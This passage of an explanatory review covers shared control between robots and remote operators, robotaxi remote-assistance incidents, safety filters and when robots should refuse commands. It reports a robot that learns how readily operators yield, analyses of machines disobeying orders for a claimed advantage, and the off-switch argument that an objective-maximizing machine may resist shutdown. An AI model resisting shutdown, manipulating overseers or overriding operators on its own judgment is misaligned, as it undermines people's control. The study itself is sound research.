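The comparison also favoured the predictive switcher. Ramesh and colleagues programmed it with the expected health for each area, so it did not have to detect the difficulties itself. EMICS did not have this information. In a collapsed building, a robot would have to detect rough ground with its camera or get the information from a drone. The experimenters also set the destinations in advance, so operators had no sign to read and little reason to leave the route. The trial therefore shows that prediction can reduce disagreements about who should drive through a difficult area, but not that it can reduce disagreements about where to go.

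### Letting trust decide how much control each side gets

Trust-based methods give more control to the side that seems more trustworthy. The software computes trust as a number during the task, whereas the earlier experiments on operators' attitudes used questionnaire ratings. In the simplest version, this number sets the software's share in the policy-blending formula. A trust of 0.7 would give the software 70% of the command, and a bad detour might reduce this to 50%.

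*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the University of Liverpool, estimates trust in both directions between the operator and the robot. It updates the estimates with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The software repeatedly plans a short way ahead and uses the estimates to adjust the degree of automation. In a navigation task with 20 people, this reduced workload by 14.3% and increased usability by 9.9% compared with switching full control between the operator and the robot.

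Gradual adjustment avoids sudden takeovers, but if neither side gives in and their trust scores stay similar, it could still end in a standstill like the one Varga and colleagues simulated.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, use trust to decide whether a robot obeys. They define a robot's autonomy as

$$L = 1 - f$$

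where $f$ is the probability that it follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning. When the relationship is stable, $L$ rises and falls with the operator's estimated trust. The software estimates trust from the timing and type of the messages that people send, after learning each person's habits in a practice session. Some people, for example, may ask robots what they are doing more often when they trust them less.

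As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the operator's trust is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability at first. An operator with high trust asks for a status report once a minute on average, and one with low trust asks three times. If the operator asks three times in the next minute, the probability of low trust rises to 79%, and the average estimate of trust falls from 0.6 to 0.43. If the robot's autonomy equals this estimate, it will follow a contradicting instruction 57% of the time.

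A disagreement can then end differently each time. If the robot made a fresh random choice whenever the operator repeated the instruction, the operator would have a 92% chance of succeeding within three attempts, but could not predict how many attempts it would take.

Li and Zhang's method continuously adjusted the robots' autonomy and tried to repair low trust, for instance by explaining a decision or giving the probability of danger. They tested it on 16 students, who played a simulated rescue game with two robots. The robots could put out fires and carry the injured, and only they could detect a gas leak that would eventually cause an explosion. In the comparison condition, each robot's autonomy stayed at a level set by the trust the student had reported after practice.

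With the new method, the teams avoided an explosion almost every time, which was a significant improvement. The students also sent fewer commands. Successful games took about as long in both conditions. All 16 students preferred the new method, but two still wanted a manual override.

In the game, the robots had the crucial information, so giving them more autonomy was likely to prevent explosions. If the student had known about a danger the robots could not detect, the same increase in autonomy could have caused an explosion. The experiment shows that a robot can get people to accept good decisions, but not that people's trust is a reliable guide to which decisions are good.

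### Is past reliability a good guide to who is right now?

A good record is useful evidence if the present disagreement resembles the earlier ones, but it can be badly misleading if it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose the operator and the software have disagreed 100 times.

| Where they disagreed | Disagreements | Software was right |
|---|---|---|
| In corridors | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Near hazard signs | 20 | 4 (20%) |
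| Total | 100 | 80 (80%) |

A single trust score of 80% would give the software most of the control at the next sign, where it is usually wrong. Separate scores for corridors and signs would avoid this mistake but need far more data. The predictive switcher similarly keeps a separate health estimate for each kind of difficulty. Even then, a record of past performance can't account for something only one side has just noticed, such as the gas leak in Li and Zhang's game.

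Operators' trust has the same limits. *Consent Chain Degradation* cites an experiment with 373 people, in which a robot's competence most influenced whether people trusted it with a task. The paper warns that people may hand over authority because a robot seems competent, without considering how much they have agreed to. If an operator lets the software drive down corridors because it does this well, that does not mean the operator has agreed to let it decide when an inspection is over.

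### Leading the operator towards a better option

The methods so far take each side's goal as given. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) instead let the robot try to change the operator's goal. They point out that the earlier hindsight-optimization method assumes people always choose the right goal. However, an operator might choose a grasp that will make the robot drop the object.

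In one approach, the robot starts moving towards the option it considers better and observes how the operator responds. From this it estimates the operator's "adaptability", the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal once they recognize it. The robot persists if the operator seems adaptable, and otherwise helps with the operator's original choice.

The robot considers five values for the person's adaptability: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all are equally likely at first, the average is 0.5. Bayes' rule lowers the average to 0.25 after the person clearly refuses once, and to about 0.17 after a second refusal.

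The robot gives way only because its designers penalized disagreement. The operator's joystick does not move this robot directly, so software rewarded only for the task would ignore the operator. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for the other, and deducted 0.32 for each step of clear disagreement. Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, the penalty for three steps is 0.96 points, just under the one-point difference between the goals, and a fourth step takes it above that difference. A higher penalty would make the robot give way sooner. In simulation, the robot sometimes reached its preferred goal even with a completely stubborn person, because it was already close by the time it recognized that the person would not change.

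Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method on 51 people, who used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other as the better first choice. One group's robot always went for its own choice, the second group's always helped with the person's choice, and the third group used the adaptive robot. Everyone did the task three times.

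Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 went along with its choice at least once and 9 did so in the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed their preference changed bottles. People gave the adaptive robot an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than the rating for the robot that ignored them. The rating was not significantly lower than the one for the robot that always followed them, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust.

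An obvious objection is that this is manipulation, because the robot learns how easily someone gives in and pushes hardest against those who do. The other bottle's advantage existed only in the scoring, so participants had no evidence that it was better and changed their minds because the robot kept moving.

In the method's defence, the robot disagreed openly. The researchers had warned people that it had "a mind of its own", its movements showed where it was trying to go, and people who insisted usually got their way. A colleague does much the same by starting towards the better exit and waiting to see if others follow. The objection is stronger if the robot could easily explain its preference but doesn't.

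A more practical problem is that an operator's adaptability doesn't depend on whether the operator is right. If two operators both notice that the robot's preferred bottle is leaking, the stubborn one will keep the robot away from it and the accommodating one will let the robot pick it up. The method works well only if the robot's judgement is usually better than the operator's, and it needs some other way to detect when it isn't.

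### Giving a reason for the switch

EMICS announces the new level of autonomy but not why it changed. Chiou and colleagues suggest that giving the reason would make hand-overs smoother. If the software announced that it was taking over because the robot had stopped, the operator at the sign would at least understand the mistake. The operator would also need a way to reply that they were still looking, to prevent the next takeover.

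Giving a reason could be more useful when the software is right. An operator who is told that the laser is failing knows why they have received control and what to look for. In the trial of the predictive switcher, one participant valued being told about problems before seeing them. The only participant who preferred EMICS said that it "makes silly mistakes which are easier to identify and correct", and that the predictive switcher's mistakes might be harder to detect. Better predictions may therefore make explanations more necessary.

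The evidence that explanations help is thin. Li and Zhang's robots explained some decisions, but they also adjusted their autonomy and repaired trust in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the explanations. Wiehr and colleagues proposed a more direct test in a driving simulator, comparing a beep alone with a beep plus an earlier request to take over, a beep plus a later explanation, and all three together. This would separate the value of a reason from the value of extra time, but the paper presents only the design. They also warn that a message must not overload someone who is trying to regain control.

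A robot can also show its intentions without words. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot moves in a way that makes its inferred goal easy to recognize. It becomes more assertive only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and it is near the goal, so an operator could correct a wrong guess before the robot has much control. However, the movement would not explain the robot's reasons for taking control.

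### Planning the disagreement as part of the task

In 2019, Chiou and colleagues called for a mathematical theory of mixed-initiative control, comparable to Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for shared control. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes one candidate. It uses a Markov decision process, a simpler relative of the model behind hindsight optimization. The model tracks the state of the task, who has the initiative, how the other side is likely to respond, and whether the team is working normally or recovering from a problem.

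The robot can then plan when to ask, wait or act, instead of following a fixed rule. The table illustrates this with invented penalties for a robot that has stopped near a sign.

| Robot's action | Cost if the operator is reading | Cost if the operator has forgotten the robot | Average cost at 50% reading | Average cost at 90% reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator in control | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
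| Take over | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Ask, and take over if there is no answer | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The robot should ask when it is unsure, but leave the operator alone when they are probably reading. The framework also considers how each choice affects later ones. If frequent questions make the operator more likely to ignore the next one, the robot should save its questions for when they matter most. An unwelcome takeover might also lead the operator to reject a useful one later.

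Shekhar and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a snowy bridge, where the operator may need to drive even if the robot estimates that autonomy would be more efficient. They report that the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, which existing methods can solve without elaborate reasoning about what each side believes about the other. But they leave the proofs and experiments to a longer paper. To use the framework on a search robot, designers would have to measure how operators respond to questions and takeovers over a whole mission, and decide how many seconds of delay to treat as equal to one interrupted inspection.

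## Who has the final say in remotely assisted vehicles in use today?

Driverless taxis and trucks get help from people in distant offices. Most companies let these people advise a vehicle but not drive it, and the vehicle's software decides whether to follow the advice. Tesla also lets them take over the driving. Incidents in 2025 and 2026 show that people make mistakes both when advising and when driving, and that software that can reject bad advice may still follow it.

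### Remote driving and remote assistance

Remote driving is teleoperation on a public road, with a person outside the vehicle steering, braking and accelerating in real time. In remote assistance, the software keeps driving while a person answers a question, approves a plan or proposes a path. That person never takes over the driving, whereas in mixed-initiative control either side can take over.

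Remote assistance can therefore reverse the usual order of authority. The person suggests an action and the car's software decides whether to take it, whereas the robot Casper, described earlier, makes suggestions for its operator to accept or reject. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then continued once the road was clear.

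### How the companies divide authority

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give a truck information or advice but cannot control its steering, brakes or accelerator. The table compares this with the replies from Waymo, Tesla and Motional.

| Company | Who starts contact | What the remote person may do | What the software may refuse | If the link fails |
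|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The software | Give information or advice | Any suggestion it cannot carry out safely | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |
| Waymo | The software | Answer questions and suggest paths | Any suggestion | The car keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over |
| Motional | The software | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct the car to move or stop in unusual situations | Any manoeuvre it detects as unsafe | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
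| Tesla | The software or a passenger | Change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, or drive it at up to 10 mph | A request for direct control | Not stated |

Waymo's assistants work from a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. Each answers one car's request, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Waymo says the software resolves most of its own questions before an assistant answers. Some assistants also deal with emergencies. After a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

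May Mobility, another of the seven, comes close to the consent rule discussed in the previous section, because either the assistant or the software can in effect block a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's normal permitted behaviour. The assistant can approve such a manoeuvre, but the software must then check it and can still reject, change or delay it.

Tesla calls remote driving a last resort. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and only if the software grants access after checking the connection. Tesla does not explain in its letter whether the software can still brake for an obstacle once the operator is driving.

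### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving through Austin, Texas, when a school bus coming the other way stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so the law required the Waymo to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account of what followed:

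1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No".
4. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. The software officially had the final say, but the person's wrong answer prevailed over the car's correct decision to stop.

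*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that this incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident at least shows a limit to those assurances. Software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. Here, the software had requested help with what it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

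Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 60% sure that the signals are active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.98} \approx 3\%$$

The car should wait if illegally passing a bus is more than about 33 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, even though trusting the assistant would probably make it right more often. Passing is probably that much worse when children may be crossing. The software could also ask a second assistant. If the two assistants' errors were independent, both would be wrong in only one of 2,500 cases, but a poor view of the bus could mislead them both.

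The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. A slow connection seems unlikely because the signals stayed on throughout, so a picture that was a fraction of a second old should still have shown them. The lack of a US licence also seems unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo requires only a local licence.

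The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. However, an update that makes a car stop for a school bus does not prevent an illegal pass if a person assisting the car remotely then gives it a reason to proceed.

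### Crashes during remote driving

Tesla has reported three crashes involving remote drivers to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in each case the car was stuck and a person tried to free it.

| Date and place | What the remote person did | Speed |
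|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Drove straight on and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Left a dead-end road for a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

Electrek reported earlier that the first crash caused a minor injury. According to Tesla's filing on the second, republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stationary and drove it into the barricade, scraping a wing and a tyre. The filing does not show whether the software had detected the barricade. The operator clearly had the final say, and the 10 mph limit kept the damage small but did not prevent the crash.

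In both Austin crashes, the safety monitor requested help, but Tesla's letter to Markey does not mention safety monitors as a source of such requests. The data fields in the January filing list the automated driving system as engaged and give no driver type, although a person was driving remotely according to the written account. A count of remote-driving crashes based on those fields would have missed this one. The Houston crash was the first that Tesla coded as remote operation.

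Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. But crash reports leave out the interventions that went well, and Tesla does not disclose how many of those there were, so the reports can't be used to judge how risky remote driving is.

### The rules in Germany and California

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, according to heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars*. The ordinance, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), makes the remote person the legal driver for as long as they are controlling the vehicle or have a duty to control it. Its main requirements are:

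- **Place:** The driver and the equipment must be in Germany, and the vehicle must stay within an approved operating area.
- **Driver:** The driver must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper (the person or company responsible for it), and have held a suitable European licence for three years without a break.
- **Training:** The training must cover delay, video faults, and how to take over and hand back control.
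- **Evaluation:** The keeper must pay for or carry out independent research on safety and the effects on drivers, and report after three years.

The ordinance also defines a "minimal-risk state", in which the vehicle stands still in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. Either the driver or the vehicle can initiate the move to this state, so even a person who is legally the driver may not be able to keep the vehicle moving. Whoever operates the remote-driving system is liable for accidents even if not at fault, according to the law firm CMS in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

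Under the ordinance, a person who drove a car into a tree stump would count as its driver, but someone who only answered a question about a school bus would not. A separate German law covers vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas and provides for their remote "technical supervision".

California regulates both remote drivers and remote assistants. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the revised text from that January, defines a "remote driver" as someone who performs at least part of the driving in real time. A "remote assistant" gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, and can prompt it to reach a safe stop, but does not drive. The adopted rules set licensing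 and training standards for both, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

California police can issue a notice to the manufacturer if a vehicle appears to break a traffic law while its software is driving. This presumably applies to cases like the school bus, because the software was still driving when it acted on the assistant's answer. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, so neither the software nor the remote assistant has the final say on that decision.

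Some tools are hard to classify under these definitions. Waymo has one for moving a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at fixed angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and says nobody has used the tool outside training. But a person who decides when the car moves and at which angle is arguably doing part of the driving.

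### Who is more likely to be right?

Delay matters most when the person is driving. The German ordinance measures it as the distance a vehicle travels without its remote driver's control because of the time the data takes to arrive:

$$d = v\,t$$

During a 0.3-second delay, a car travels about 0.3 metres at 2 mph, 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. The driver's reaction time adds to these distances. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of that length can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

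Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds to its US centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad. May Mobility's is usually 0.10 to 0.14 seconds but can reach 0.5. At Motional, data takes 0.3 seconds to travel from the car to the assistant and 0.08 seconds to return. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

In remote assistance, the time a person needs to look and answer usually causes more delay than the network. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres while an assistant thinks for three seconds. The extra tenth of a second it takes to reach an assistant in the Philippines adds only half a metre. The software is therefore more likely to be right about moving objects, so it makes sense to let it reject a path that has become unsafe. The assistant is more likely to correctly interpret an unusual road closure or a police officer's gesture.

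That advantage depends on what the person can see. An assistant relies on the vehicle's cameras and sensors, so glare or a badly placed camera can mislead both the assistant and the software. A remote driver also cannot feel the ground changing under the wheels or get out to check the grass for a stump.

An assistant who serves many vehicles has less time for each one. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They work about 11,800 hours a week in total, and the cars make 400,000 trips, so even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend less than two minutes on the average trip. Waymo argues that short tasks help limit fatigue. But an assistant who joins for a few seconds has not seen what happened before the question, and Waymo assesses its assistants partly on how quickly they answer.

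### What the companies do not publish

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help vehicles. Waymo considers this a trade secret but said it now gets fewer requests per mile. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but this drop in share doesn't show whether its cars need less help overall.

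None of the seven letters gives the number of suggestions the software rejected, or how often it was right to reject them. There are also few public records of advice that went wrong. Markey asked for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported none. Waymo declined to answer. Its assistant had made the mistake in Austin five weeks earlier, and the NTSB published its account two weeks after Waymo's reply. Tesla skipped the question, although two of its remote drivers had already crashed.

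Waymo had an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025. The auditors looked at training and daily operations, and checked that staff were assisting rather than driving. By Waymo's description, they did not measure how often assistants' answers were wrong.

A rejection rate alone would be hard to interpret. If the software rejected 1% of suggestions, the assistants might be making few mistakes, or the software might be missing most of them. To show which, a company would have to review a sample of both accepted and rejected suggestions and publish how often the assistants and the software were each wrong.

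## When should a robot refuse its operator's command?

A robot should refuse a command when refusing would probably prevent more harm than it would risk by blocking an operator who may be right. This rule is hard to apply because the software has to estimate how likely the operator is to be wrong, using sensors that may also be wrong. Robotaxi companies mostly let their software reject a remote assistant's advice, but a remotely driven robot has to deal with direct commands.

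### Should the operator always prevail?

People who think a robot should always obey its operator can point out that the operator has to answer for what the robot does, and it would be unfair to blame someone for a machine they could not control. The operator may also know something the sensors miss, such as that a crowd is about to step into a lift, or that a pile of rubble is only loose paper. Designers can't list every such case in advance, so they can't write a rule that blocks only the bad commands. Emergencies make this harder because they produce unusual commands and unreliable sensor readings at the same time. An operator who knows that the robot will obey can at least plan around its faults.

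A robot that always obeys will carry out its operator's mistakes. The operator may be exhausted, as the drivers at the World Trade Center were, may knock the joystick while reaching for a radio, or may be watching video that is half a second old. Holding the operator responsible afterwards does not help an injured bystander, who never agreed to depend on one person's concentration. The person at the controls may not even be the intended operator. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives an example for each side. A self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

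The case for obeying a command is strongest when the operator gave it deliberately, and weakest when it was a slip. The robot may not be able to distinguish the two from the joystick signal alone, because both can produce exactly the same one.

### Safety filters

Refusal doesn't have to be all or nothing. A safety filter is software that checks each command against a safety limit and changes it only as much as the limit requires. One common limit applies to the speed at which the robot approaches an obstacle:

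$$v \le k\,(d - d_{\min})$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed, and $k$ sets how early the robot must slow down. Suppose $k$ is 1 per second, the obstacle is 0.8 m away and the minimum is 0.5 m. The limit is then 0.3 m/s, so the filter cuts a command of 0.6 m/s to 0.3 m/s. It would not change a command of 0.2 m/s or a command to back away.

| Distance to the obstacle | Speed limit | What happens to a command of 0.6 m/s |
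|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | No change |
| 1.1 m | 0.6 m/s | No change |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | Cut to 0.3 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | Cut to 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | The robot stops |

If the operator keeps pushing forward from 0.8 m, the robot will be 0.61 m from the obstacle after one second and 0.54 m after two. In theory it keeps slowing and never crosses the 0.5 m line. Only movement towards the obstacle is limited. A robot travelling at 0.6 m/s in a direction 60 degrees away from the obstacle approaches it at only 0.3 m/s, so it can continue at full speed.

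A filter changes the operator's command only near the limit, so the operator has full control most of the time, whereas a blend changes the command whenever the software would do something different. A filter also doesn't need to infer the operator's goal. It would let the operator stop at the hazard sign from earlier sections and read it for as long as they liked.

But the filter depends on its measurements and on a minimum distance that somebody chose beforehand. Suppose a box has narrowed a doorway to 0.9 m. The centre of a robot in the middle of the gap would be 0.45 m from each side. That is less than the minimum, so the filter would keep the robot out even if it was 0.5 m wide and the operator could see that it would fit. If the laser can't detect a rope stretched across the next doorway, the same filter will let the robot drive into the rope at full speed.

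### A legged robot and some ropes

Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, tested people with ropes of this kind. Their robot was a four-legged machine weighing 15 kg. Its software planned ten seconds ahead and used a limit much like the one above, with the same minimum distance of 0.5 m, measured to the centre of each obstacle. (The "CBF" in the title stands for control barrier function, the mathematical name for this type of limit.)

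The robot blended the software's command with the operator's, giving the software's command a weight of 0.3 while the operator left the joystick alone and 0.1 as soon as the operator moved it. Ten people drove the robot around ten posts in a laboratory. Each did two trials by hand, two with shared control, and one more with ropes that the laser scanner could not detect.

| Average per trial | By hand | Shared control |
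|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 24.6 s | 26.4 s |
| Share of time using the joystick | 88% | 42% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle's centre | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |
| Time spent closer than 0.5 m | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |

Nobody hit anything in the 50 trials. Shared control halved the operators' effort, measured by how much they moved the joystick, and nine of the ten would have preferred it for a long shift. It did not make driving significantly safer, as measured by either the smallest distance or the time spent inside the margin.

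The robot could enter the margin because the limit was soft, meaning the software could break it at a penalty. The limit was soft since a strict one may leave no acceptable movement when the operator is pushing the other way. In simulation, a strict limit did little better. In about 60% of steps inside the margin, the planner ran out of time and returned a movement that broke the limit. Sambhus and colleagues say they cannot guarantee collision avoidance, because the operator may do something the software did not predict.

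A weight of 0.1 leaves the software almost no power to refuse a command. If the operator commanded 0.4 m/s forward and the software commanded 0.4 m/s backward, the robot would still go forward at 0.32 m/s. This weight is sensible near an invisible rope, where the software's commands are worth very little, but it would be a poor choice if the operator had just knocked the joystick towards a post. A filter after the blend would help with the post but not the rope.

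In the rope trials, people could steer around obstacles the software had missed. It is unclear how much the lower weight helped, because nobody drove around the ropes with the weight fixed at 0.3. The operators also stood beside the room with a clear view, and someone relying on a video feed might have missed the ropes too.

Tests with simulated operators provide some evidence for letting software intervene. When Sambhus and colleagues made a simulated operator's commands highly erratic, the robot reached its target within 130 seconds in 5 of 10 trials without the software's help and in all 10 with it.

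### Why an obedient robot can do no better than its orders

Milli and colleagues studied the question mathematically. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot wants the same outcome as the person but has to learn what that is from the orders. They define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value of what it does over what the person told it to do:

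$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\,]$$

A robot that always obeys takes the action its operator orders, so $\Delta$ is always zero. If the operator gives the best order nine times out of ten, the robot does the best thing equally often, and it can improve on this only by sometimes disobeying.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on its best estimate of what a person wants, even when that means disobeying, does at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided its model of the person is correct. It does better unless the person's orders are always the best ones. The robot can learn what a fallible person wants from a long series of orders because good orders are more likely than bad ones. In simulation, robots eventually gained more from disobeying people who made more mistakes, but took longer to learn what those people wanted.

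All of this depends on the robot having a correct model of what the operator values. Suppose a robot can back away from its destination, stay where it is or drive on, and its model includes only how much the operator values progress. Driving on is best if the operator values progress, and backing away is best if the operator wants less of it. Staying put is never better than both, so the robot would always treat an order to wait beside a hazard sign as a mistake and refuse it. Adding the value of reading the sign to the model would make the order reasonable.

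Milli and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in simulations. When the robot's model left out things the person cared about, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When the model included irrelevant preferences, the robot obeyed more than it needed to at first but eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. Designers should therefore err on the side of including too many possible preferences.

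They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether its model could explain each one on its own. With their preferred estimation method, a sound model should nearly always be able to explain a single order. If the model often can't, it is probably incomplete and the robot should go on obeying. In simulation, this reduced the damage from missing preferences and did no harm when the model was complete.

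They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience". This is good advice when the disagreement is about what the operator wants. It is less convincing when the disagreement is about physical facts, because in their model the robot and the person both see the situation correctly. A robot may have a poor idea of why its operator wants to enter a room and still measure the distance to the door frame accurately. It makes sense for the software to defer on goals and to be firmer about avoiding collisions when it can measure distances well.

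Orders to stop are a special case. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) points out that a machine designed to maximize some objective may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Stopping a ground robot rarely causes much harm, so the robot would need a very good reason to refuse, such as being in the middle of a level crossing.

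### Weighing the two mistakes

Let $p$ be the probability that a command is wrong. Obeying a wrong command causes harm, and refusing a right one has a cost too, such as a delay in reaching a victim. The robot should refuse if

$$p \times \text{harm} > (1 - p) \times \text{cost of blocking}$$

Suppose obeying a wrong command causes a loss of 100, blocking a right one causes a loss of 10, and $p$ is the probability that the command is wrong. If $p$ is 0.2, obeying has an expected loss of 20 and refusing has an expected loss of 8, so the robot should refuse. If $p$ is 0.05, the expected losses are 5 and 9.5, so it should obey. The break-even point is $10/110$, or about 9%. The robot should sometimes refuse a command that is probably right, because obeying a wrong command does much more harm than blocking a right one.

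The answer changes between a 5% and a 20% chance that the command is wrong, so the software has to estimate that chance accurately. Software is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the commands it rates as 20% likely to be wrong are actually wrong. The table shows what happens over 100 commands when the software is poorly calibrated.

| Software's estimate | True share of wrong commands | What the robot does | Total cost | Cost of the better choice |
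|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Refuses | 800 | 800 |
| 20% | 5% | Refuses | 950 | 500 |
| 5% | 5% | Obeys | 500 | 500 |
| 5% | 20% | Obeys | 2,000 | 800 |

The probability has to apply to the command the operator has just given, so a general record of how often the operator has been right won't supply it. Such a record misleads trust-weighted control for the same reason. Someone also has to decide that a collision is ten times as bad as a delay, and a rescue team searching for survivors might choose a much lower ratio.

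Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulated test of how robots decide whether to refuse a command. A robot receives commands of uncertain risk and can comply, refuse with or without an explanation, ask for clarification or propose something safer. The test measures how well the robot's refusals match the real danger and how many harmful commands it follows. One of the simple robots included for comparison obeys everything, and another refuses whenever its estimate of the risk passes a fixed threshold, set to 0.5 by default. If that estimate is the probability that a command is wrong, 0.5 would be the right threshold only if following a wrong command did as much harm as blocking a right one.

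Kuzmenko and Shvai found that ruling out risky actions in advance eliminated unsafe obedience. Training methods designed for safety also made robots more reliable under difficult conditions, but more prone to excessive caution. The study simulated people in software, basing their reactions on human ratings of short written scenarios. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that exceeds the robot's weight limit. The human raters gave the highest trust ratings to refusals that offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley for the crate.

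A robot can also ask the operator to repeat the command. Suppose $p$ is 0.2, and an operator repeats a slip 10% of the time but a deliberate command 95% of the time. If the operator repeats the command, the probability that it is wrong falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%$$

The robot should obey if the operator repeats the command. This guards against accidental commands, such as those from a knocked joystick, but not against an operator's false beliefs. An operator who hasn't noticed a hole in the floor will repeat the command to drive into it.

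### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of automation repeatedly overriding people is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up under some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air) was too high.

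As the aircraft first entered service, a high reading from either of two sensors could activate MCAS. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, describes how a false reading then produced a cycle:

1. MCAS pushed the nose down because of the false reading.
2. The pilot used a switch on the control wheel to bring the nose back up.
3. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, the reading was still high, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

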